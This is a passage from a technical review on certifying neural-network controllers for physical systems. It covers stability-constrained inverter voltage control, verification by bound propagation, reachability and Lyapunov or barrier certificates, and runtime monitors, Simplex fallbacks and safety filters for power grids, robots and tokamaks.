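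The quadratic library could not express the cart and pole's equations exactly, so the success shows only that an approximate formula can be good enough for control. Such a formula can still fail badly outside the data it was fitted to. For example, $\theta - \theta^3/6$ matches $\sin\theta$ to within 1% up to 57°, but at 172° it gives −1.5 instead of 0.14. Zolman and colleagues ended simulated episodes that left a bounding box, because their fitted models could diverge. This keeps the policy from training on runaway predictions, but the real system can still leave the box.

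A short formula does have the advantage of being readable. An engineer who knew which way the actuator pushes would have spotted the wrong sign in the toy surrogate $0.72x - 0.36u$ at once, even though ensemble disagreement could not reveal it.

### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

The constraints discussed so far apply mostly to models, but designers can also constrain the policy. Solar inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by injecting or absorbing reactive power. If they respond too strongly to each other's effects, the voltages oscillate. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevent this by restricting the shape of the learned policy.

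Let $v$ be the list of voltages and $q$ the list of reactive power injections. At each step, the inverters move a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the output of a learned function $\phi$, and the grid responds:

$$q_{k+1} = q_k + \epsilon\,\big(\phi(v_k) - q_k\big), \qquad v_{k+1} = X q_{k+1} + \hat v$$

The matrix $X$ depends on the lines' reactances, and $\hat v$ is what the voltages would be without reactive power control. The function $\phi$ has to be monotone, which for a single inverter means that a higher voltage never leads it to inject more reactive power. For the whole network the condition is

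$$\big(\phi(v) - \phi(v')\big)^{\top}(v - v') \le 0 \quad \text{for all } v, v'$$

Training cannot break this condition because the network's form enforces it. Yuan and colleagues train a network $g$ that is convex whatever its parameters, and set $\phi = -\nabla g$. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so $\phi$ is always monotone. Using a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from equilibrium that shrinks at every step, they prove that the voltages settle at a single equilibrium from any starting point if

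$$\epsilon < \min\left\{1,\ \frac{2}{1 + L^2\|X\|^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply $\phi$ responds to voltage.

The stability guarantee holds for any convex neural network, however badly trained. It assumes a tree-shaped grid, linearised power-flow equations, and active power that stays nearly constant while the voltages settle. Under the full power-flow equations, the proof guarantees stability only near the equilibrium, in a region of unknown size. Limited noise and modelling errors cause only limited deviations.

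An example with one inverter shows what the theorem leaves out. Let $\phi(v) = -L(v-1)$, with $LX = 0.5$, and let the uncontrolled voltage be 1.10 times nominal. The voltage settles at

$$v = 1 + \frac{0.10}{1 + 0.5} \approx 1.067$$

This equilibrium is stable, but its voltage is above the usual limit of 1.05. Yuan and colleagues leave voltage limits out of their constraints because the inverters may lack the capacity to meet them.

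A stability guarantee can stop applying when the grid changes. In the example, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $1 - \epsilon(1 + LX)$. With $\epsilon = 0.9$ the factor is −0.35, and the deviation soon vanishes. If an operator reroutes the supply through a longer line and triples $X$, the factor becomes −1.25, and each oscillation is 25% larger than the last until the inverter reaches its limits. The theorem still holds, but for the new grid it requires $\epsilon$ below about 0.62. An engineer who had considered this switching option could have chosen $\epsilon = 0.6$, which meets the requirement for both grids.

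The software that runs on the inverters can also differ from the policy in the proof. Yuan and colleagues clip each inverter's output to its capacity but leave this step out of their analysis. Clipping preserves monotonicity for inverters that use only their own voltage. When inverters share measurements, however, one inverter's response may compensate for another's. An inverter at its limit can no longer do this, so the network as a whole may violate the condition.

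*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) addresses grids that units can join or leave. Its neural controllers keep the network stable by limiting the network's gain, which is how much it can amplify a disturbance. One version lets engineers recheck the stability guarantee locally when a unit joins. Another can allow less cautious control, but it requires information about how units affect each other across the whole network.

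## Proving properties of a neural controller before use

Yuan and colleagues obtained their stability proof by restricting the shape of the policy. Designers can also train a policy without such restrictions and then try to prove properties of the finished network. Unlike an average score, a proof covers every point of a continuous region, including rare points that test runs miss. The proof's value depends on whether it applies to the network alone or to the whole closed loop.

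### The network alone and the closed loop

A proof about the network alone shows that every input in a set $Y$ gives an output in a range $U$. A proof about the closed loop shows that the plant stays in a safe set $S$ from every starting state in a set $X_0$:

$$\pi(y)\in U \ \text{ for all } y\in Y \qquad\qquad x_0\in X_0 \ \Rightarrow\ x_k\in S \ \text{ for all } k\le T$$

A policy with two neurons is enough to show the difference:

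$$\pi(x) = 0.5 - \max(0,\,x+0.5) + \max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

The policy returns $-x$ when $x$ is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, $-0.5$ when $x$ is above that range, and $0.5$ when $x$ is below it. The command therefore never exceeds 0.5 in size. When this policy controls the toy plant $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + 0.4u_k$, a state starting at $x=1.9$ moves to 1.89 and eventually converges to zero. A state starting at $x=2.1$ moves to 2.11 and then grows without limit, although every command is within the proven range.

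Each kind of proof has a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the one for networks alone, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports on the one for closed loops.

### Bound propagation by hand

Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, has to bound the two-neuron policy's command for $x$ between −1 and 1. The simplest way is to find each neuron's range first. The first neuron, $\max(0, x+0.5)$, lies between 0 and 1.5, and the second, $\max(0, x-0.5)$, lies between 0 and 0.5. The command is then at least $0.5-1.5+0=-1$ and at most $0.5-0+0.5=1$. These bounds are correct, but they give a range twice as wide as the true one because they combine values that the neurons never have at the same $x$. For example, the lower bound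 uses 1.5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, but the first reaches 1.5 only at $x=1$, where the second is 0.5.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on $x$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it encloses a neuron between two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ can be anywhere from $l<0$ to $r>0$, then

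$$\alpha z \ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{r\,(z-l)}{r-l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The first neuron's input runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so its output is at most $0.75(x+1)$. The second neuron's output is at least $\alpha(x-0.5)$, and $\alpha=0.75$ turns out to be the best choice. Substituting both lines gives

$$\pi(x) \ \ge\ 0.5 - 0.75(x+1) + 0.75(x-0.5) \ =\ -0.625$$

The terms in $x$ cancel, which the simpler method could not achieve. By symmetry the command is at most 0.625.

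Splitting the input range at 0 makes both the lower and upper bounds on the command exact. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always on and equals $x+0.5$. The second neuron's output is at least $x-0.5$, so the command is at least −0.5. For $x$ between −1 and 0, the second neuron is always off, and the same calculation shows that the command is never negative.

This procedure of bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that placed first in VNN-COMP 2026, can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics card. If a verifier runs out of time before it can decide whether the property holds, it returns "unknown".

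Proofs about networks alone can involve very large networks. One set of problems in VNN-COMP uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems let only one pixel vary. Time is still a constraint. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds in 5% of 60,000 checks of much smaller image classifiers.

### Reachability, and why its bounds grow

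Reachability analysis applies such bounds to the loop. Starting from $X_0$, the verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets up to step $T$ contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for $T$ steps. If one does, the controller may still be safe, because the computed sets usually include states the loop can't reach.

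The toy loop shows how quickly they can grow. Suppose $x_0$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. In this range the policy returns $-x$, so the true state is multiplied by 0.7 at every step. A verifier that keeps only separate ranges for $x$ and $u$ has to allow for a command that pushes the state away from zero, so it computes the largest next state as $1.1\times0.1+0.4\times0.1=0.15$. After ten steps its bound is 2.4, although the true state is within 0.003 of zero. The computed set then includes states from which the plant would diverge.

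Better tools track the relation between state and command from step to step, so their result is exact in this example. With curved dynamics, some slack remains in every step. Each step passes a set that is too large to the next, so the slack compounds much as a surrogate's prediction errors do. Splitting $X_0$ into smaller sets reduces the slack, but each set needs its own analysis.

### What closed-loop tools can prove

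In the 2026 closed-loop competition, four tools attempted 12 problems. The table shows four of the problems.

| Plant | State variables | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved safety, in about 3 s or less |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 50 | One tool took 33 s, another 58 min, and a third could not prove it |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 500 | One tool proved it in 227 s, after shrinking each starting range to 40% |
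| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No tool proved it for the full set of starts |

The difficulty of verification depends on more than the number of state variables. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart is hard to verify because of its frequent control steps, and the spacecraft because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target. The spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the set one tool computed for it "explodes over time". For the cart, cutting each of four starting ranges to 40% of its width leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

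No controller in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although one became several times faster on some of them. For comparison, Degrave and colleagues' tokamak policy issued 10,000 commands a second, so 500 control steps would cover a twentieth of a second of plasma control.

Training a controller on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it much faster to verify. In a navigation problem, one tool took 2.3 seconds to verify a policy trained this way, compared with 412 seconds for a conventionally trained policy.

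### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate avoids following trajectories step by step, so it has no time limit. Let $F(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$ be the next state under the policy. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the target $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$:

$$V(x^*)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for } x\ne x^*, \qquad V(F(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

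$V$ can only go down, so the state must approach the target. For the two-neuron policy, $V=x^2$ falls whenever $x$ is between −2 and 2 and not zero. Beyond 2 it rises, because the plant diverges there.

It is not enough to show that $V$ falls everywhere in a box. A trajectory can leave the box while $V$ is falling and reach states that the proof does not cover. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check, for every $x$ in the box $B$, that

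$$V(x)\ge\rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big[\,V(F(x))\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ F(x)\in B\,\big]$$

The states in the box with $V<\rho$ then form a forward invariant set, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the target.

A barrier certificate proves safety without requiring the plant to settle. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. In continuous time, the condition is

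$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ \ge\ -\alpha\,h \qquad \text{wherever } h\ge 0$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so no trajectory crosses from safe to unsafe.

For the car heading towards a wall, a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the strongest possible deceleration. At 100 km/h and ten metres from the wall, with $a$ at 8 m/s², $h$ is about −38 metres, so the certificate classes this state as unsafe. (Engineers can also enforce a barrier condition during operation instead of proving it in advance.)

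### Training against a solver

Finding $V$ or $h$ by hand is difficult for most nonlinear plants, so researchers train a second network to represent it. A common procedure is counterexample-guided training:

1. Sample states from the region and train the policy and $V$ together, with a penalty such as $\max\big(0,\ V(F(x))-(1-\kappa)V(x)\big)$ for each violation.
2. Search for further violations by following the gradient of the penalty. Add any that turn up to the training data, and train again.
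3. Once this quick search finds nothing, pass both networks to a solver, which tries to prove the conditions for every state in the region.
4. If the solver returns a counterexample, a state that violates a condition, add it to the data and go back to step 1.

Training only reduces the average violation, as with a physics penalty. The solver provides the proof, which is valid regardless of how the networks were trained. However, the procedure may never produce a proof, either because the solver keeps finding counterexamples or because it runs out of time.

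*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a successful run on the Lorenz system, three equations that began as a crude model of convection. The policy and $V$ each had one hidden layer of 80 neurons, and the solver confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout the chosen region.

Designers can also give the solver less to prove. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, so the solver only has to check that the function decreases. For example, $V(x)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)\|^2+\epsilon\|x-x^*\|^2$ is positive everywhere except at the target $x^*$, for any network $\phi$ and any positive $\epsilon$. A neural $V$ may not be necessary. *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues,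 2024) found that simple quadratic functions did surprisingly well against more sophisticated ones.

A certificate can also cover a range of plants. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) treats the plant's varying parameters as extra inputs and looks for a policy and a $V$ that work for every combination of state and parameters. This resembles domain randomisation, but the aim is a guarantee over the whole range instead of good average performance. The first stage of training stops when the violation rate falls below 1%, which gives a promising candidate but not yet a proof.

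Every added parameter also enlarges the region the solver has to search. The VNN-COMP problems on safety certificates have two to six state variables, and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact verification is hard to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

### Worst-case guarantees for power grids

Power grids are the largest systems on which neural networks have been verified, but the work mostly covers networks that predict an operating point, not closed-loop control. Given the load at each bus, these networks predict the cheapest way to run the grid. The verifier looks for the worst violation of an operating limit over a whole range of loads.

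*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020) calculated exact worst cases by turning the neural network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which each neuron is either on or off. In 18 of 35 networks, the worst generator violation was at the generator that covers any difference between predicted generation and load. Limiting the other generators' set-points might not prevent this violation, because that generator must still cover the difference.

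Changing how a neural network is trained can reduce its worst-case constraint violations. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), an ordinary penalty for exceeding generator limits reduced the worst generation violation by at least 25%. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) instead penalised a bound on the worst violation, which they computed during training with linear bound propagation. They tested this on grids of 57 to 793 buses, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

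The table shows their results for networks that predict the voltage at every bus of the largest grid. Voltages are fractions of the nominal value, and power is in multiples of a reference power.

| Limit | Training | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Voltage | With bound penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Generator power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
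| Generator power | With bound penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For the ordinary networks, that range is too wide for the proof to be useful. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds on generator power mainly to loose relaxations and a 300-second time limit. The bound penalty greatly reduced the proven violations, but the worst test results were similar or slightly worse, so part of its benefit may be that it makes the network easier to analyse. The 0.35 figure is still seven times the usual voltage tolerance of 5%.

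The result for the 57-bus grid is more encouraging. With the bound penalty, the verifier proved that the predicted voltages never overload a line for any combination of loads in the range, which is a much stronger result than passing 5,000 tests. But the inputs were loads on a fixed grid, so the proof does not cover a line outage. It also concerns a single operating point, not a sequence of decisions.

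Closed-loop work on grids is smaller in scale. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) applied counterexample-guided training to microgrids, vehicle platoons and drone formations. Its policies and Lyapunov functions were three-layer networks with 64 units per hidden layer.

### Fluid flows and tokamaks

A literature search in late 2026 found no closed-loop proof for a neural controller of a fluid flow or any other plant governed by partial differential equations. It found none for a tokamak either. Such a proof may exist, but none of the 12 problems in the closed-loop competition involves such a plant.

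Verification gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Even after drastic simplification, Plotzki and Peitz needed 200 variables to represent their two-dimensional convection flow. Halving each variable's range once gives 4,096 boxes for a 12-variable quadrotor but about $10^{60}$ for 200 variables. Verifiers don't need to split every range, but they can't split many. A proof for the compressed flow would also have to account for what the compression left out.

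The closest attempt for tokamaks concerns a network that predicts the plasma's equilibrium rather than controlling it. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025) trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons on plasmas with elongations from 1 to 3. They then used a solver to check whether the predicted magnetic axis, the centre of the nested magnetic surfaces, could lie away from its expected position.

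The solver found no counterexample within the trained range of elongations, but found one in every interval it searched between 4.0 and 4.5. The other shape parameters stayed fixed. The test derived its threshold from the network's own predictions, so it checks the network's consistency rather than its accuracy.

The queries that found no counterexample took seconds. Locating the axis for a single plasma shape took nearly five hours as one query, and about 45 minutes after Rizqan and colleagues split the search region into eight parts. An operator could run such checks before an experiment, but not during a discharge.

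### The proof concerns the model

Every closed-loop proof represents the plant with a function $f$, and its result holds for that function. For the earlier toy surrogate that overstated the command's effect, $V=x^2$ is a valid Lyapunov function under the policy $u=-0.2x$ from every starting state, but the plant diverges under the same policy. Using a better solver would not reveal the problem, because the proof is correct for the surrogate.

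Small differences in the model can change whether a property holds. In the closed-loop competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its required range on time if each command stays constant for 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modeled the commands as changing continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late under the same controller.

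Researchers sometimes choose a model partly because it is easier for the solver to handle. One VNN-COMP problem on quadrotor stability replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network fitted to them, so the solver doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof of stability then applies to the fitted network, and extending it to the real equations would take a separate argument.

The policy in the proof can also differ from the software that runs on the machine, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to a limit can change depending on how a computer runs the network. A modest safety margin should cover rounding errors, but errors in the model of the plant can be much larger.

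### Adding a bounded model error

The usual reply is that a proof can allow for error in the model. Suppose the plant follows $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,\pi(x_k))+w_k$, where $w_k$ is anything the model gets wrong, and suppose this error can add at most $\nu$ to $V$ in one step. If $V$ starts at or below $\rho$, then after one step

$$V(x_{k+1}) \ \le\ (1-\kappa)\rho + \nu \ \le\ \rho \qquad \text{provided that } \nu \le \kappa\rho$$

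so the state never leaves the region, whatever form the error takes. Li and colleagues show how to put this condition to a verifier, by treating the error as an extra input.

For the two-neuron policy, we can use $V=|x|$ on the region where $|x|\le 0.5$. The loop multiplies $|x|$ by 0.7 there, so $\kappa=0.3$ and the proof holds for errors up to 0.15. A constant error of 0.12 moves the resting point to $x=0.4$, which is inaccurate but stable. With a constant error of 0.2, the state passes 0.5, the command reaches its limit, and the state grows without bound. The guarantee therefore depends on evidence that the error stays below 0.15.

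With trusted equations, an engineer can obtain such a bound by varying the uncertain parameters over their plausible ranges. Without them, the engineer can use the largest error on past records, but that bound can fail completely outside those records. The earlier surrogate that got the sign of the command's effect wrong had a measured error close to zero. A proof based on that error would approve the policy $u=2x$ with a huge margin, although the plant diverges under it.

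A more cautious engineer could let the error bound grow with distance from the data. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) allows for disturbance limits that depend on the state, but notes that $V$ must then decrease under every permitted disturbance, which makes both training and verification much harder. If the bound is too large, it may be that no policy can pass verification.

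Someone still has to justify how fast the error bound grows, for example by assuming a limit on how sharply the model's error can change between neighbouring states and commands. If two nearby measurements differ by more than this limit allows, the limit is too low, but no amount of recorded data can confirm that it is high enough for untried states and commands. Statistical methods for estimating error bounds from data also need assumptions of their own.

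## Runtime monitors, safety filters and fallback controllers

Engineers can supervise a policy during operation even if nobody can prove in advance that it will behave well. Supervision works only if a monitor detects in time that the policy is unreliable, another component supplies a better command, and that command brings the plant to a safe state.

### The Simplex architecture and its time budget

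Many such systems follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers understand well. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains when to switch between them. It may be impossible to tell whether the complex controller's command is correct, but possible to calculate the state that would result. If the simple controller could stabilise the plant from that state, the system carries out the command. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

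*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback controller does not have to perform as well as the policy. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural policy and retrain it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of proving the fallback safe in advance, so the fallback can itself be a neural network.

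The switch has to happen while the fallback can still recover the plant:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{switch}} \ <\ t_{\text{recoverable}}$$

The right-hand side is the time from the start of the fault until the plant leaves the region from which the fallback can recover it.

The toy plant $x_{k+1}=1.1x_k+0.4u_k$ shows how quickly a delay uses up this budget. Suppose commands can't exceed 0.5 in size and the fallback is the two-neuron policy from the previous section, which recovers the plant from any state between −2 and 2. A learned policy now fails in the worst possible way and keeps commanding 0.5. Each step multiplies $x+2$ by 1.1, so the fallback can recover the plant after a delay of $n$ steps only if the fault began at

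$$x \ <\ \frac{4}{1.1^n} - 2$$

| Steps before the fallback acts | Policy must stay below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.05 |

With a delay of eight steps, the fallback may be unable to recover the plant even if the plant was at zero when the fault began. Operators with a slow monitor must therefore confine the policy to a small part of the region that the fallback could handle.

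*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing a Simplex system. It addresses this for autonomous vehicles by calculating during driving which positions the vehicle could reach under the proposed command.

### Three kinds of detector

The Simplex rule requires a model of the plant. Many monitors instead look for signs that the policy has left its training regime. An input-distance detector measures how far the state is from the average state $\mu$ in normal operation, relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$. A residual detector compares the plant's next state with a surrogate's prediction:

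$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}, \qquad r_k = \big\|x_{k+1}-\hat f(x_k,u_k)\big\|$$

The third kind uses the disagreement $\sigma$ within an ensemble of surrogates, which earlier served as a penalty in training.

Suppose an actuator sticks while the plant is in a familiar state. The distance $D$ stays small at first, and the ensemble members' predictions agree because both the state and the command are familiar. The residual grows as soon as the plant fails to respond to a command. But the residual can also be large when a normal transition is hard to predict.

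In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and making a humanoid run. They trained ten policies per task and introduced four faults: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The table shows the share of normal time steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays use a separate threshold that flags about 5% of normal steps.

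| Detector | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Input distance | 38.5% | 53 steps |
| Ensemble disagreement | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Prediction residual | 24.0% | 12 steps |
| ACTI, the new method | 12.8% | 11 steps |

ACTI compares a model that predicts the next state with one that works backwards to the previous state. A version without the backward model had a similar false-alarm rate and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this version. The improvement over a plain residual seems to come from simpler changes, such as adjusting for what is normal at each moment of an episode and averaging the score over 20 steps.

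For faults of medium strength, averaging made a faulty step more likely to score higher than a normal one (a probability of 0.969, up from 0.929), but it delayed the alarm by four steps. On the toy plant, four more steps of delay would shrink the policy's permitted range from 1.63 to 0.48.

These false-alarm rates are much too high for a monitor that stops the plant at every alarm. The DIII-D shape policy issues 4,000 commands a second, so a detector that flags 5% of normal steps would raise 200 false alarms a second. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter target for humanoid robots in simulation, with false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes. On real robots, its residual-based monitor detected 89% of problems in 78 trials.

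Some faults also produce plausible readings. When Mittag and colleagues delayed the observations by a few steps, ACTI scored only about 0.68 on two of the tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. In their tests, eight of the 15 detectors also gave significantly different outputs early and late in episodes that contained no fault. The common practice of evaluating detectors by comparing their outputs before and after a fault can therefore count ordinary drift as detection.

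### Unusual inputs and unsafe outcomes

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to an unsafe outcome. One DIII-D policy was trained around a low-confinement plasma but still held an H-mode plasma under much stronger heating. A monitor that stopped every unfamiliar plasma would have ended that discharge unnecessarily. Conversely, a plasma disrupted with the tearing controller at the lower bound on beam power, even though the controller was operating on plasmas similar to its training data.

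A faulty sensor can mislead the monitor as well as the policy. In the simulated ITER-scale plasma with a biased energy reading, the reading settled near its target while the true energy was 18% too high. A monitor that used the same reading would have been unlikely to raise an alarm once the plasma had settled. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) observes that existing guarantees for runtime assurance assume the monitor's estimate is either correct or only randomly wrong. Those guarantees therefore don't cover a constant bias.

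Even a correct alarm is useful only if a response can still prevent the failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this on simulated robot arms whose policies turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulator's full state throughout each episode, then restarted from the saved points with different responses. In the main test of one policy, 66 episodes failed. Only 14 of them had any point from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go of any object and backs away, raised this to 34. In the other 32, neither response would have had an even chance of success, however early the alarm came. With a deliberately weakened policy, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures.

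One monitor also raised its alarms too late, at step 133 of 220 on average. The last recoverable point typically came at step 44 without the script and step 64 with it.

Whether an alarm system is worth having also depends on the cost of false alarms. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor catches in time, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on good runs. If each caught failure saves $S$ and each unnecessary intervention costs $C$, the monitor pays for itself when

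$$p\,d\,S \ >\ (1-p)\,f\,C$$

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a more detailed version for robots that stop and start again. They weighted a restart the same as ten typical successful episodes. On that assumption, even a detector that caught every failure would break even only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0–3.3% of successful episodes. The monitor with the late alarms caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, well above its break-even rate of 1.01%, so never intervening was better. A tokamak monitor could raise many more false alarms and still be worth using, because a disruption can do far more harm than an unnecessary shutdown.

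### Correcting individual commands

A Simplex system switches controllers completely, whereas a safety filter can leave the policy in charge and change only its unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that intervene gradually as the plant approaches a limit. They can use the barrier condition from the previous section, where $h$ is negative outside the safe set. At each moment, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the condition:

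$$u = \arg\min_{u'}\ \|u'-\pi(y)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha h$$

For a coil with a current limit of 12.5 kA, like the one that ended a discharge on EAST, $h$ could be 12.5 kA minus the current. With $\alpha = 10$ per second, the filter would let the current rise by up to 25 kA per second at 10 kA, by up to 5 kA per second at 12 kA, and not at all at the limit. The filter would leave the policy unrestricted at low currents and restrict it gradually near the limit.

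The filter has to predict how a command affects $h$. The plasma and the neighbouring coils also induce current in the coil, so a filter whose model omits them could allow too much voltage. A badly wrong model can make the filter harmful. If a filter used the toy surrogate that got the sign of the command's effect wrong, it would raise $u$ to lower $x$, which would raise $x$ on the real plant.

The actuators may also be too weak for any command to satisfy the condition. Designers have to build the actuators' limits into $h$, just as $h$ included the braking distance for the car heading towards a wall. If $h$ is a neural network, it may be wrong. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that tests the barrier condition during operation and raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that it does not hold.

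Power grids have discrete actions such as opening a line, so their filters often simulate each proposed action one step ahead and reject it if any limit would be exceeded. This check is weaker than the Simplex rule because it tests only whether the next state is within limits, not whether the plant can recover from it. Suppose the toy plant has a safety limit of 3 and is at 1.95 when the policy commands 0.5. The next state is 2.345, so a one-step filter approves the command. From there, no permitted command can bring the plant back, and it crosses the limit 12 steps later.

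### A safety filter on a simulated grid

Malik tested a one-step filter in Grid2Op in April 2026. The study compared an ordinary policy with a two-level policy that first chooses a goal for the grid's topology. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Loading is the highest load on any line during an episode, as a share of that line's limit, and all values are averages.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Actions rejected |
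|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal operation | Policy alone | 164 | 92% | – |
| | Policy with filter | 188 | 89% | – |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Policy alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Policy alone | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Filter without two-level policy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
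| | Two-level policy alone | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After an outage, the filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival time. The average peak loading was still 114%, although Malik describes the loading limit as a hard constraint that the filter enforces. An outage can overload a line by itself, and rejecting bad actions does not remove that overload.

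The two-level policy survived every outage test, but the filter rejected only one action in every four episodes, so it is unlikely to account for most of that success. Malik gives no outage results for the two-level policy without the filter, which would have shown how much the filter contributed. The test on the larger grid was too easy to show which part of the design helps with transfer. On that grid, the filter without the two-level policy rejected 18.8 actions per episode and had a slightly higher peak loading than the two-level policy alone.

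The outage results come from only 20 episodes per controller, so a controller that survives all 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Malik gives no episode count for the comparison on the larger grid. If the paper's default of five applies, that upper limit rises to 45%.

The paper is also inconsistent on important details. It describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines. The filter's loading limit is 100% in the main text and 98% in the appendix. In one description, the filter replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe action, and in another it replaces it with no action. The filter-only controller is sometimes described as the ordinary policy with a filter and sometimes as random actions with a filter. The text also contains an instruction to replace two figures.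 The large improvement after outages may well be real, but someone else would need to reproduce it before anyone relied on the exact numbers.

A more basic limitation is that the filter checks actions with the same simulator that represents the grid in the test, so its model of the grid is perfect apart from errors in forecast loads. The test therefore measures how much one-step foresight helps when the equations, topology and measurements are correct, but not how often a filter approves a dangerous action because its model is wrong. With a limit of 98%, underestimating a line's loading by just over two percentage points would be enough to let an overload through.

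Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast and reliable surrogate or conservative approximations. A more informative test would give the filter an outdated topology or slightly wrong line properties, leave the simulated grid unchanged, and count the unsafe actions the filter approves.

### Protection on tokamaks

Tokamaks already combine several kinds of protection. On the DIII-D tokamak, the learned shape policy of Subbotin and colleagues could run alongside a conventional controller for the plasma's vertical position. The conventional controller acted 20,000 times a second, five times as often as the policy, and the control system added their commands. In one discharge, the operators switched off the conventional controller at 3 seconds, and control remained equally good until the end. That result is better evidence for the policy than its performance while both were running,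 but it comes from only one discharge.

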